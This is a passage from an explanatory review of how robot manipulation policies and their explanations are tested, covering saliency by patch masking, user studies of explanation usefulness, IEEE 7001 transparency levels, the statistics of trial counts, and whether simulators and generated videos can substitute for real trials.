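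4. Repeat this 100 times with different selections, and score each patch by the average difference when it was blurred.

They blur the patches instead of blacking them out because the policy might react to the unusual sight of a black patch. Blurring reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The next step is to ask whether the important patches are the ones that should be important. Zhang and colleagues divide the image into the robot, the things that the task involves, and irrelevant things such as wallpaper, reflections and stray objects. They then take the highest-scoring patches, up to a chosen share of the total score, and calculate the nuisance mass ratio:

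NMR = irrelevant patches in this group / all patches in this group.

If the group has 20 patches and 6 of them show wallpaper, the ratio is 0.3. A policy that relied only on the robot and the task would have a ratio of 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the nuisance mass ratio predicts success on new tasks. They trained π0.5 on one set of simulated tasks, then measured its success and the ratio on 41 tasks, 23 of them new to it. The correlation was −0.77, so the robot tended to fail more often on tasks where it relied more on irrelevant parts of the picture.

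The correlation of −0.77 is weaker evidence of prediction than it seems. It is the strongest of five results, each with a different cut-off for the highest-scoring patches, and it pools familiar and new tasks. If π0.5 succeeds more often on familiar tasks and relies less on the background there, the difference between the two groups could produce much of the correlation. A separate correlation for the 23 new tasks would be more convincing.

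The experiment also covers only one policy, so it does not show that testers can use the ratio to pick the better of two policies. To show this, they would have to measure the ratio for several policies on familiar tasks and then check whether the policies with low ratios do better on new tasks.

Attention maps, which show how strongly a network weights each part of the image, are an alternative that takes less computation. Zhang and colleagues altered irrelevant parts of the picture and compared the change in each map with the change in the robot's command. The correlations were between 0.64 and 0.78 for their own maps and between 0.49 and 0.64 for attention maps. This comparison favors their method because it builds its maps from changes in the command. Their method also takes about 5 seconds per moment, while the policy can compute a command in 0.08 seconds, so it is better suited to investigating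 a failure afterward than to warning of one as it happens.

Masking can miss a cause when the same information appears twice. If both of a robot's cameras show the cup, masking it in one view may not change the robot's action, even though the robot needs at least one view to find the cup. Masking random patches across all the cameras at once helps, because some of the masks will cover the cup in both views.

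## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An accurate and faithful explanation may still be useless to the person who receives it. Researchers test usefulness by giving people explanations and measuring either their opinions of the explanations or what they can do afterwards. Opinions are easier to collect, but they are a poor guide to whether people will repair the robot, predict its movements or stop it in time.

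### What user studies measure

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 studies in which people received explanations from many kinds of AI systems. The explanations generally made people feel they understood the system better, but the effects were mixed when researchers tested that understanding.

These are the main measures, with a sample item or task for each, adapted to robots:

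| Measure | Sample item or task | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate from 1 to 5: "This explanation of how the robot works has sufficient detail" | The detail may be wrong |
| Trust | Rate from 1 to 5: "I am wary of the robot" (agreement lowers the score) | The robot may not deserve the trust |
| Prediction | Pause a video as the arm nears two cups, and ask which one it will pick up | People may ignore the explanation when nobody asks them to predict |
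| Fault and remedy | Show a robot that has stopped beside a table, and ask why it stopped and what would get it moving | The explanation may give the answer away |
| Time | Count the seconds until the robot is working again | People may be quick because they did not read the explanation |
| Reliance | The robot reports a secure grasp; ask whether to let it lift the jar | People may agree with the robot at the wrong times |

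The first two items come from questionnaires that Robert Hoffman and colleagues presented in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). The items leave a blank for the system's name, which *Features of Explainability* (2022), for example, fills with "app". Some studies score trust and distrust separately. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), the two scores had a correlation of −0.6, so people who expressed more trust tended to express less distrust.

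One statement on the satisfaction questionnaire is that the explanation lets people judge when to trust the system and when not to. People can agree with it and be mistaken, so a tester also has to check their decisions.

Suppose a robot reports 100 times that its grasp is secure, and 80 of the reports are right. Three operators decide whether to let it lift the jar:

- Ana accepts every report, so she makes the right decision 80 times.
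- Ben knows that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, so he accepts 80 per cent of its reports at random. He accepts 64 correct reports and rejects 4 wrong ones, which makes 68 right decisions.
- Cleo looks at the gripper before deciding. She accepts 72 correct reports and rejects 12 wrong ones, which makes 84 right decisions.

A trust questionnaire would probably put Ana first. A study that compared average reliance with average reliability would rate Ben and Cleo equally, because each accepts 80 reports and 80 are right, yet Ben makes twice as many mistakes as Cleo. A better measure is

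P(accept | report right) − P(accept | report wrong),

which is 0 for Ana, 0 for Ben and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for Cleo. An explanation improves reliance if it increases this difference. Even then, the tester should report both probabilities, because lifting a jar that is about to slip may cost far more than an unnecessary check.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues for the US military research agency DARPA, recommends evaluating the person and the machine together, as this measure does. It also describes prediction tasks as promising for studying how people think a system works.

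### Finding the fault and the remedy

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, ran an early test of whether explanations help untrained people get a robot working again. A simulated one-armed robot on wheels had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It stopped because of one of six faults, such as the object being missing, hidden, out of reach or too close to other objects. Each fault had one correct remedy, which a person could choose but the robot could not carry out.

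Participants received one of four kinds of message, or none. These are the messages for a hidden object:

| Condition | Message |
|---|---|
| None | No message |
| Action | The robot could not find the object |
| Action and context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view |
| Action and history | The robot finished scanning where it was but could not find the object |
| Action, history and context | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden from view |

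All participants first watched three videos of the robot succeeding. They then saw six failures without any message and had to identify the cause and the remedy for each. Finally, they did the same for 12 new failures with the messages for their condition. Das and colleagues measured how much each person's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed and wrong answers, improved from the first set of failures to the second.

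The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who had answered everything correctly before seeing any message, leaving 70 people, with 13 to 15 in each condition. Messages with context improved fault-finding significantly more than no message or messages without context did. The reported test statistics imply an advantage over no message of roughly 1.2 standard deviations for identifying the fault and 1.0 for identifying the remedy, where a standard deviation is the typical spread between people in the same condition. These effects are large, but the estimates are imprecise because there were so few people.

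Messages with history also helped people find the fault. People who received history did better on remedies than those who received no message, but the overall test for history was not statistically significant. Das and colleagues conclude that messages with both history and context work best, especially for faults hidden inside the robot.

The right message makes the fault easy to identify, because "hidden from view" is itself the answer. Asking people for the remedy is a better test of usefulness, since they have to work out that they should move whatever is in the way. The evidence was weaker here, and the overall effect of context on remedies only approached significance.

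In a second study, Das and colleagues used a small neural network, trained on kitchen simulations, to write the messages. They asked 41 people to diagnose failures in a simulated office, giving each person the network's messages, handwritten messages or none. Those who received the network's messages identified faults significantly better than those who received none, but their advantage in finding remedies was not quite significant. Das and colleagues describe the network's messages as just as effective as handwritten ones because they found no significant difference between the two. With only 12 to 15 people in each condition, however, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The versions of the network they trained got an average of 18 per cent of the messages wrong. A useful further test would measure how often a wrong message leads people to the wrong remedy.

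*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that people can get better at repairing a system without getting better at judging whether they have repaired it. The study gave 22 people plans for a simulated rescue by four robots. Most of the plans were based on false information, such as the wrong speed for an ambulance. Participants could ask why a task had gone to one robot and not another, then correct the information.

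Half of the participants received a table comparing the times of the two plans. The others received sentences that also listed what each robot could do and what each task required. People with the fuller explanations corrected 62.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 29.5 per cent for people with the tables. They also made fewer unnecessary changes, 1.3 on average against 5.2. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because the fuller explanations displayed many of the incorrect values.

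At the end of each scenario, participants judged whether the plan was now correct. They were right 18.2 per cent of the time with the fuller explanations and 22.7 per cent with the tables. Errors remained in 75 per cent of the scenarios with the fuller explanations and in all of those with the tables, so people usually thought they had finished when they had not. Someone who made this mistake with a kitchen robot would restart it with a fault still present. Tests of explanations should therefore measure whether people can tell if the robot is ready to restart, as well as whether they can identify what is wrong with it.

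Language models can now write such messages fluently, but the reader may still not know what the words refer to. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, using written requests for help in a browser game. In one task, the player had to connect two robot parts with invented names, such as "Vornak" and "Torvin". The parts were labelled for "experts" but not for "novices", so a request that used only the names was nearly useless to a novice. Requests that also described the parts' shape or colour tended to work better.

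| Author of the request | Success of experts | Success of novices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.2% | 47.9% | 28.3 points |
| Language models | 73.9% | 57.5% | 16.4 points |

Novices did better with the models' requests on all four tasks, but Ekpo and colleagues collected the two sets of results separately, and the models' results rest on only 24 requests. The comparison therefore does not establish that models write better requests than people, though it does show that an average over all readers can hide a large group the message does not help. The people who wrote requests knew what information their readers might lack, and more than half of the novices' attempts still failed.

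Robots sometimes explain themselves to get better teaching from a person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment in which a real robot arm states what it is unsure about and then asks for a demonstration. People who receive this explanation are compared with people who have only watched the robot's behaviour. The quality of the demonstration is the measure of the explanation, so a person could dislike the explanation and still benefit the robot.

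### Trust and speed

*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviews 32 papers on robots and virtual characters that explain themselves through speech, text, pictures or movement. It groups the results by trust, robustness (whether people and robots avoid failures together) and efficiency (how quickly they finish).

| Measure | Significant benefit | No significant difference | No statistical test |
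|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 papers | 1 | 8 |
| Robustness | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Wallkötter and colleagues conclude that explanations clearly increase trust in virtual agents, but they find only some support for the same effect with physical ones. The difference matters because many experiments, including Das and colleagues', use videos or simulations, where participants do not have to decide whether to put a hand next to a robot's gripper.

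The results for efficiency are mixed. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that people may lose as much time taking in an explanation as they save by making fewer mistakes. If so, explanations should help more when mistakes are more serious. Ten seconds of reading is worthwhile if it prevents a broken jar, but not if the robot would have picked the object up on its second try anyway.

The trust results are harder to interpret. A count of papers doesn't show how large the effects were, and researchers' choices about which studies to publish may partly explain why there are no negative results. The studies also measured trust mainly by questionnaire. Increased trust is a benefit only if people previously trusted the robot too little.

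### Why people like explanations that do not help

People may respond to the form of an explanation without using its content. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if given no reason, 94 per cent if told the person was in a rush, and 93 per cent if told "because I have to make copies". The last reason gave no information, since everybody in the queue had to make copies.

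When the request was for 20 pages, 24 per cent of people agreed whether they heard the empty reason or no reason, compared with 42 per cent of those who heard the real reason. People were apparently more attentive when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues divided 30 people using a nutrition app into groups that received no explanations, empty explanations or real ones. The groups given empty and real explanations reported similar levels of trust, though the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. Researchers can easily add an empty explanation to a robot study, such as "I stopped because I could not continue". If participants are as satisfied with the empty explanation as with a real one, the questionnaire is not measuring the value of the information.

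*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's opinions and their skill at prediction indicate how well they make decisions with an AI system. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals, each with a simulated AI system's judgement of whether the meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. The system was wrong about six of the meals. It explained half of its judgements with pictures of similar meals and the other half with a list of the main ingredients.

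In one experiment, with 183 people in the final analysis, participants predicted the system's answer. They preferred explanations that showed similar meals to ones that listed ingredients, and trusted them more. In another experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves while seeing the system's recommendation and explanation. They preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients more, but recognised the system's errors better when the explanation showed similar meals.

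A researcher who measured only preference in the decision task would therefore have chosen the explanation that made errors harder to spot. Buçinca and colleagues think prediction tasks mislead because they require people to study the explanation, whereas people making an ordinary decision often ignore it because careful thought takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations hid the bias as when they revealed it.

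Their results do not establish that opinions are always uninformative. Both kinds of explanation came from a simulated system, the topic was nutrition, and mistakes had little consequence for the participants. Prediction is also a more natural task with robots than with a nutrition adviser, because somebody sharing a kitchen with a robot arm needs to know where it will move next. Prediction is the bystander's actual task, but it is only a substitute for the task of a technician who must choose a repair, so Buçinca and colleagues' warning applies to the technician.

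In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) later responded to the claim that people ignore explanations. They ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the system's answer much easier to check, and did little when checking remained difficult. On this account, people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort. For example, a person can check a robot's explanation that "the grasp is secure because both fingers are touching the jar" just by looking, but would find it harder to check one about the estimated friction of the glass.

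People can also rely on a robot too much when it explains nothing. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues reported an experiment in which a robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room. For 13 of them, it made an obvious mistake on the way. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an exit that the participants had not used, although they could have left the way they had come in. All 26 followed its directions, including the 13 who had seen it make a mistake.

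In a small follow-up, the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the route they knew.

People may have had sensible reasons for this behaviour. In a university building, they may assume that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into danger, and a robot that is bad at finding a meeting room might still be able to find the emergency exits. The result also differs from the group's earlier work in a simulated building, where a single mistake greatly reduced people's trust in the robot. In one of those simulations, with 319 people, the robot could regain trust by apologising, promising to do better or giving a reason to follow it. This worked when the robot was asking people to follow it again, but not immediately after the mistake.

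These experiments give reason to doubt that questionnaires about virtual robots predict how people behave around real ones. They also show why explanations should not aim to increase trust. Everyone already followed the real robot, so an explanation could only have helped by making people hesitate when the robot was about to lead them the wrong way. To test whether explanations do this, a study has to include cases in which the robot is wrong and count how many people refuse to follow it.

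### What people ask a household robot

In most of these experiments, researchers decide in advance what the robot will explain. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) instead asked 100 people what they wanted to know. Each person watched several short videos of robots doing housework, read two reports of a robot's day, and wrote questions for the robot. This produced 1,893 usable questions, which one researcher sorted into 12 categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79 per cent of them.

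The most common questions were about details of what the robot had done (21.4 per cent), such as "What temperature did you cook the food at?" Questions about the robot's abilities came next (12.6 per cent), followed by questions about how well the task had gone (10.7 per cent). "Why" questions, which research on explanations usually studies, made up 9.8 per cent.

Participants also rated how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each question, on a scale from 1 to 5. Questions about potential problems, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", had the highest average, at 4.01. "Why" questions had the second lowest, at 3.58. The gap is statistically significant but small. The ratings are also opinions, and someone who considers a question unimportant may change their mind after the robot breaks something.

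How people learn about the robot's work also affects what they ask. People asked about details in 36 per cent of their questions after a written report and 16 per cent after a video, since a video already shows most of the details. People with little experience of robots asked for details more often than experienced people (23.3 against 15.7 per cent), though only 24 participants counted as experienced.

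Existing metrics cover these questions unevenly. Tests of failure explanations cover what went wrong and why, but only 71 of the 1,893 questions, less than 4 per cent, fall into the three subcategories directly about failures or problems. The share is low partly because the videos came largely from companies' and laboratories' demonstrations, and only a few of the written reports included a failure. People standing next to a robot that had just stopped would presumably ask mostly about the failure.

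Answers about details are easy to check if the robot keeps a good record. For example, a tester can compare the stated cooking temperature with the log. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without such records, a language model may make up an answer. Questions about ability need a different test, because "Can you do that faster?" calls for a forecast. The tester has to record the robot's answer, then run the task at the higher speed and measure the success rate. Similarly, a tester can ask what the robot would do about dropped clothing, then drop a shirt and compare its response with its answer. None of the user-study measures described above tests forecasts this way, although a wrong forecast could lead an owner to leave the robot alone with a task it can't do.

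Some questions, such as "Did you enjoy the task?", have no obvious correct answer. People also seem to expect robots to explain their actions in terms of mental states. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, collected 1,800 explanations that 180 people would expect from household robots. Most referred to what the robot perceived, knew or wanted, even for the least human-looking robot. A language model can easily produce a sentence like "I wanted to keep the plant healthy", regardless of what caused the arm to pick up the watering can. Such a sentence may satisfy people because it takes the form they expect, which is another reason to test faithfulness separately.

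### Transparency levels that an inspector can check

IEEE 7001-2021, a technical standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, avoids opinions by specifying what information a system must provide. It sets levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. A robot can therefore have a high level for one group and a low level for another. Alan Winfield and colleagues, who worked on the standard, described the levels for users in a 2021 article on the draft:

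1. The user has a manual that describes how the system works and what it will do in typical situations.
2. The user has interactive training material for practising with the system.
3. The user can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief, immediate explanation.
4. The user can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanations to the user's needs.

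An inspector can check most of this without surveying anyone. At Level 3, for example, the inspector interrupts a task, asks the robot why it moved its arm, and records whether it answers. Two inspectors should usually agree, whereas two groups of users may give the same robot quite different trust scores. A buyer can also use the levels to state a requirement before the robot exists, which isn't possible with a questionnaire.

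Level 4 covers the "what if" questions that Wachowiak and colleagues' participants rated most important, and Level 3 covers the "why" questions that they rated near the bottom. But a higher level is not necessarily better for everyone. A continuous commentary could distract somebody carrying a hot pan past the robot, so the people responsible for a robot have to choose the level that suits its risks.

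For accident investigators, the upper levels concern what the robot records, including its decisions and the reasons for them. These requirements are hard for a VLA to meet. An engineer can log every picture, command and reasoning trace, but the experiments with replaced traces showed that the reasons in a trace may have little to do with the robot's movement.

The standard defines transparency as honest information about the causes of behaviour, but an inspector can check that a robot gives an answer much more easily than whether the answer is honest. A robot that replies "I stopped because I could not continue" has responded to the question at Level 3. To find out whether the reply is accurate and useful, the inspector would have to create a known fault, check the answer against it, and see whether a user who reads the answer can get the robot working again.

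## How many trials are needed, and what simulators can stand in for

If an inspector freezes a robot's camera once, and the robot stops safely and gives the right reason, the inspector knows that the robot can do this but not how often it will. Repeating the test gives a rate, but tests on real robots usually have too few trials to make it precise. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Of the 89 papers that reported tests on a real robot, 19 did not give the number of trials. Among those that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15.

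### The interval around a rate

A confidence interval is the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If an event happens in s of n trials, p̂ is s/n, and z is 1.96 (for 95 per cent confidence), the limits of the Wilson interval are

(2np̂ + z² ± z√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)) / (2(n + z²)).

If a robot does no harm in 10 trials, p̂ is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/13.84, or 28 per cent. Ten harmless trials are therefore weak evidence of safety. A robot that breaks a jar in a quarter of its attempts has a 6 per cent chance of breaking none in 10 attempts.

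| Observed rate | Interval with 10 trials | Interval with 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 28% | 0 to 4% |
| 50% | 24 to 76% | 40 to 60% |
| 90% | 60 to 98% | 83 to 94% |

Ruling out a harm rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a harmful event. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. The Wilson formula gives about 380 trials because it allows for error in both directions. In general, n clean trials rule out rates above about 3/n. A single harmful event raises the requirement from about 300 trials to about 470.

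Comparing two conditions is harder still. On the real arm tested by Suh and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials when the scene camera's image was black and 5 of 10 when it was frozen. If someone dealt those 20 results at random into two groups of ten, the split would be at least this uneven 14 per cent of the time, according to a two-sided Fisher test. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 per cent before they call a difference reliable. The trials therefore don't establish that freezing is worse than blackout for this robot, although the simulated results also suggest it is. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 90 and 50 per cent would require 20 to 25 trials per condition. A difference between 70 and 50 per cent would require about 93.

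The same trials are conclusive about the wrist camera. There were ten successes with working cameras and none with either wrist-camera fault. A difference that large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times.

The contact results are much weaker. The nine successes with a black scene picture included two unintended contacts, a rate of 22 per cent. The 10 trials with working cameras had none, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 28 per cent.

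### Why failures take more trials than successes

Harmful events are usually rarer than task failures, and differences between the rates of rare events are small in absolute terms. In simulation, π0.5 dropped the object in 4 per cent of episodes when the wrist camera's picture went black after the grasp and in 2 per cent when it froze. A tester would need about 1,140 episodes per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Suh and colleagues ran 150. Running 1,140 episodes of both conditions on a real robot would take 76 hours at two minutes per attempt.

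A robot can't drop an object it never picked up, so a policy that misses every grasp has a drop rate of zero. Similarly, a tester can only score explanations of failures when the policy fails. Estimating the accuracy of those explanations to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 failures, and a policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time needs about 2,000 episodes to produce them. Introducing faults on purpose is quicker, but the score then applies to those faults rather than to naturally occurring ones.

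Each condition needs its own trials. LIBERO-MOR's 22 perturbations at three levels make 66 conditions, so 100 real trials of each would take 220 hours for one policy at two minutes per trial. More comparisons also mean more false alarms. A common way to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent is to divide that 5 per cent among the comparisons. With four camera faults each compared with working cameras, the threshold for each comparison would be 1.25 per cent. The drop from 10 successes with working cameras to 5 with a frozen scene picture has a p-value of 3 per cent on Fisher's exact test, so it passes the usual 5 per cent threshold but would fail the stricter one.

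Testing can also damage the robot. An arm that repeatedly presses against a cupboard may bend a finger or loosen a joint, so later trials test a robot in worse condition. Mixing the order of the conditions at least keeps the damage from affecting only the condition tested last.

Stopping episodes early saves time and reduces wear on the robot, but it can miss later failures. When GR00T had no readings of its own joints, it dropped the object more often with a black wrist-camera image than with a frozen one. The difference was 36 percentage points, but it fell to 16 when Suh and colleagues counted only the first 105 steps.

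All these trial counts assume independent trials, and robot trials often aren't. Suh and colleagues ran 150 episodes per condition, using 15 starting positions for each of 10 tasks. If one bowl is especially slippery, all 15 episodes with it may go wrong together. To allow for this, Suh and colleagues repeatedly drew ten tasks at random, with repeats, and recalculated the difference between conditions each time. For π0.5 without joint readings, the drop rate was 22 points higher with a black picture than with a frozen one, with an interval from 8 to 39 points. Treating every episode as independent would give an interval from about 14 to 30 points, roughly half as wide.

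The problem is worse if nobody resets the scene between jobs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, points out that each job starts from whatever state the earlier jobs left behind. If a robot knocks over a bin during its third job, it may fail the next 17 because of it. Ten runs of 20 jobs are therefore closer to 10 independent observations than to 200.

Running more episodes also can't show what would happen if the engineers retrained the policy. Suh and colleagues trained one copy of each main version, so their intervals apply only to those copies.

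### Getting more from each trial

When a tester compares two conditions by pairing episodes that start identically, only the pairs with different outcomes count towards the comparison. If the conditions are equally good, each of those pairs is equally likely to favour either one.

Suppose the 9 and 5 successes had come from 10 pairs, and the black picture had done at least as well in every pair. Four pairs would then favour the black picture, and none would favour the frozen one. If neither condition were better, four differing pairs would still all favour the same one 12.5 per cent of the time, so even this result would be inconclusive. Getting below 5 per cent takes at least six differing pairs, all favouring the same condition.

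In larger experiments, pairing can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose two conditions have success rates of 70 and 50 per cent, with only the first succeeding in 25 per cent of pairs and only the second in 5 per cent. About 57 pairs, or 114 trials, give the same chance of detecting the difference as 186 unpaired trials. Pairing saves nothing if the two outcomes in a pair are unrelated. This is more likely on real robots than in simulation, because small changes in light or object position can alter the outcome even when the tester tries to repeat the starting setup exactly.

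Testers can also save trials by stopping once the answer is clear, but they need a test designed for stopping early. If two systems perform equally well, someone who checks an ordinary 5 per cent significance test ten times as results come in, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly find a difference nearly one time in five. Sequential tests prevent this by setting stricter limits at each check. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test called N-SCORE, which accepts graded measures of performance as well as success or failure, and evaluates it on data from more than 4,500 real-robot episodes. In principle, N-SCORE could also compare systems on measures of harm, such as the peak force in each episode.

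Adaptive sampling instead chooses where to test. If a robot almost always succeeds with light objects and almost always fails with heavy ones, further trials at either extreme add little information about where it starts to fail. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, applied this idea to simulated arms that pick up and place objects. The method has two stages:

1. Spread trials evenly over the ranges of conditions such as friction, weight, object size and number of obstacles. Kim ran 10,000 on each of two arms.
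2. Divide each range into ten parts, find the parts where the success rate was between 30 and 70 per cent, and run more trials where these parts overlap. Kim ran another 10,000 on one arm, a Franka.

From the results, Kim derives a formula for the friction coefficient μ at which an object of mass m kilograms has an even chance of success:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The formula gives about 0.56 for a half-kilogram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. An engineer could use it to decide which objects the robot should refuse.

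The evidence that the second stage improved the map is weak. The Franka's success rate rose from 33.3 per cent in the first stage to 63.9 per cent in the second, which Kim takes as confirmation that the method found the boundary between success and failure. But a mixture of easy and hopeless cases could also average 63.9 per cent. The AUROC of a model that predicts failures rose from 0.754 to 0.780, but the second figure comes from a different mix of cases. The controller was a fixed script, and the boundary for a learned policy may be much less regular.

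The method also looks for the boundary between success and failure, which may differ from the boundary between harmless and harmful behaviour. A robot might fail harmlessly in all the conditions where it succeeds about half the time, and do its worst damage in conditions where it never succeeds.

### What carries over from simulation

Simulated trials cost little and break nothing, so most of the numbers above would be affordable if simulation could replace the real robot. The camera-fault tests show that whether it can depends on what is being measured. Wrist-camera faults were disastrous in both settings, so the broad pattern of success carried over, but the success rates did not. When the scene image was black from the start, π0.5 succeeded in 23 per cent of simulated episodes and 9 of 10 real ones, although the robot and the task were also different.

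Frozen pictures drove the simulated joints towards their limits but did not consistently do the same to the real joints. One likely reason is that the real arm's controller limited the size of each movement and kept the joints at least one degree inside their limits. The operator also ended some failed trials early, which gave the joints less time to drift. In addition, the simulated measure covered only two joints, while the real one covered them all. Contact rates aren't comparable either, because the operator recorded only whether any contact occurred in a trial. Suh and colleagues reported force only for the simulation, so their study can't show whether the simulated forces are realistic.

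Some of the joint results agreed between simulation and the real arm. When the wrist camera's picture was black, the real arm failed every trial, with or without readings of its joints. But with the readings, the closest a joint came to its limit was typically about 10 degrees, compared with less than half a degree without them. The readings gave GR00T a similar benefit in simulation.

Simulators are generally weak at modelling contact. They solve its equations approximately, which can let a finger sink into the object it is holding. Abuelsamen describes a set of two-handed grasps that succeeded 54 per cent of the time in one simulator. When another group tested the same grasps in a second simulator with lower friction, the success rate halved and the hands sank more than a centimetre into the objects. Forces calculated from such contacts need checking against a real force sensor before being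 used to predict breakage.

Even success rates can be badly wrong in simulation. In another case that Abuelsamen cites, a policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials but 47 of 50 real trials of the same task, a gap far too large to be chance.

Kim reports an even larger gap between two simulators. A GR00T model succeeded in 97.65 per cent of LIBERO episodes and in none of 68 industrial scenarios in Nvidia's Isaac Sim. Kim attributes this to the change of simulator, but the tasks appear to have changed as well. All seven VLAs Kim tested scored zero on the industrial scenarios, which could also mean that something in the set-up stopped them all from working. Rebuilding LIBERO's scenes in Isaac Sim would distinguish between these explanations.

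*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* proposes several measures of agreement between simulated and real tests, but does not yet report results. Two of them are the difference in success rates and the difference between the paths the robot takes. A third, the mean maximum rank violation, measures how badly the simulator misranks policies. For each policy, the tester finds the largest real gap in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps across policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80, 70 and 40 per cent of the time, and the simulator swaps the first two. The gaps are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, and the average is 6.7. A tester could calculate the same figure for drops or contact, and a simulator might rank policies well by success but badly by these.

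A simulator with known errors can still save real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number n of real trials, reproduce each one in simulation, and then run a large number N of extra simulations. In its simplest form, their estimate of real performance is

average of the N simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs.

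If the extra simulations average 0.80 and the real scores in the pairs are on average 0.12 lower than the simulated ones, the estimated real score is 0.68. Running more simulations makes the 0.80 more precise, but not the 0.12. If simulations are unlimited and real and simulated scores vary equally, the method gives a more precise estimate than the real trials alone only when the correlation between paired scores is above 0.5.

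Badithela and colleagues tested this with 60 pairs and mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, the correlation was 0.72 and the method saved more than 25 per cent of the real trials. For π0, with objects in four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20 per cent. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator results apparently reflected that one position was harder than the others, but not which objects would be difficult in the easier positions.

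Their scores measure progress on the task. The same correction could work for measures of harm, but a few real trials would still not be enough to rule out rare accidents. Sixty real trials without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to 6 per cent. If the accidents come from something missing in the simulator, such as a cable that snags, no number of simulations will reveal them.

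### Generated videos as tests

Building a simulated copy of every kitchen takes a lot of work, so some researchers use video models instead. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called HF-WM. It takes the first camera image and the policy's sequence of movement commands, and generates a video of what would happen. GPT-5 then classifies the video as a success or a failure.

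For six policies in the same 90 real sessions, the success rates from the videos had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and differed from them by 2.4 points on average. The policies came in almost the same order in both. But with only six policies, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.85 to nearly 1. Errors in individual sessions can also cancel out. If the videos showed ten false successes and ten false failures, the overall success rate would still be exactly right.

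The commands also appear to come from the real sessions. If so, each policy chose them while seeing the real scene, and they can hint at the outcome. For example, a robot that misses a cup may reach for it again. The test would then show only that HF-WM can reconstruct sessions that have already happened. Showing that it can reduce the number of real trials needed would require a harder test, in which the policy reacts to the generated images.

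Video models have difficulty with failures because their training videos mostly show successes. Tu and colleagues measured how far the movements in each video departed from the commands. For OSCAR, one of the best earlier models, the error was 0.45 for successful episodes and 0.71 for failed ones, while for HF-WM it was 0.33 and 0.34. They lowered the error and narrowed the gap partly by altering commands from successful episodes, for example by reopening the gripper, and rewarding the model for videos that followed the new commands and looked physically plausible. Before this training, a cup in one video stayed in the air after the gripper released it. An evaluator with that flaw would miss a dropped cup, which a test of harm has to count.

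Tu and colleagues checked only success against the real sessions, so their result doesn't validate HF-WM for contact, force or harm. A judge could look for visible events such as drops and displaced objects, and a tester could check its answers against an operator's notes from the real trials. Force is harder to judge because a video of a gripper holding a glass looks much the same at 5 newtons and at 50, until the glass breaks.

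### Abnormal conditions have no known frequencies

Even perfect measurements under each condition don't give the probability that a robot will fail in use. That also depends on how often each condition occurs:

P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition).

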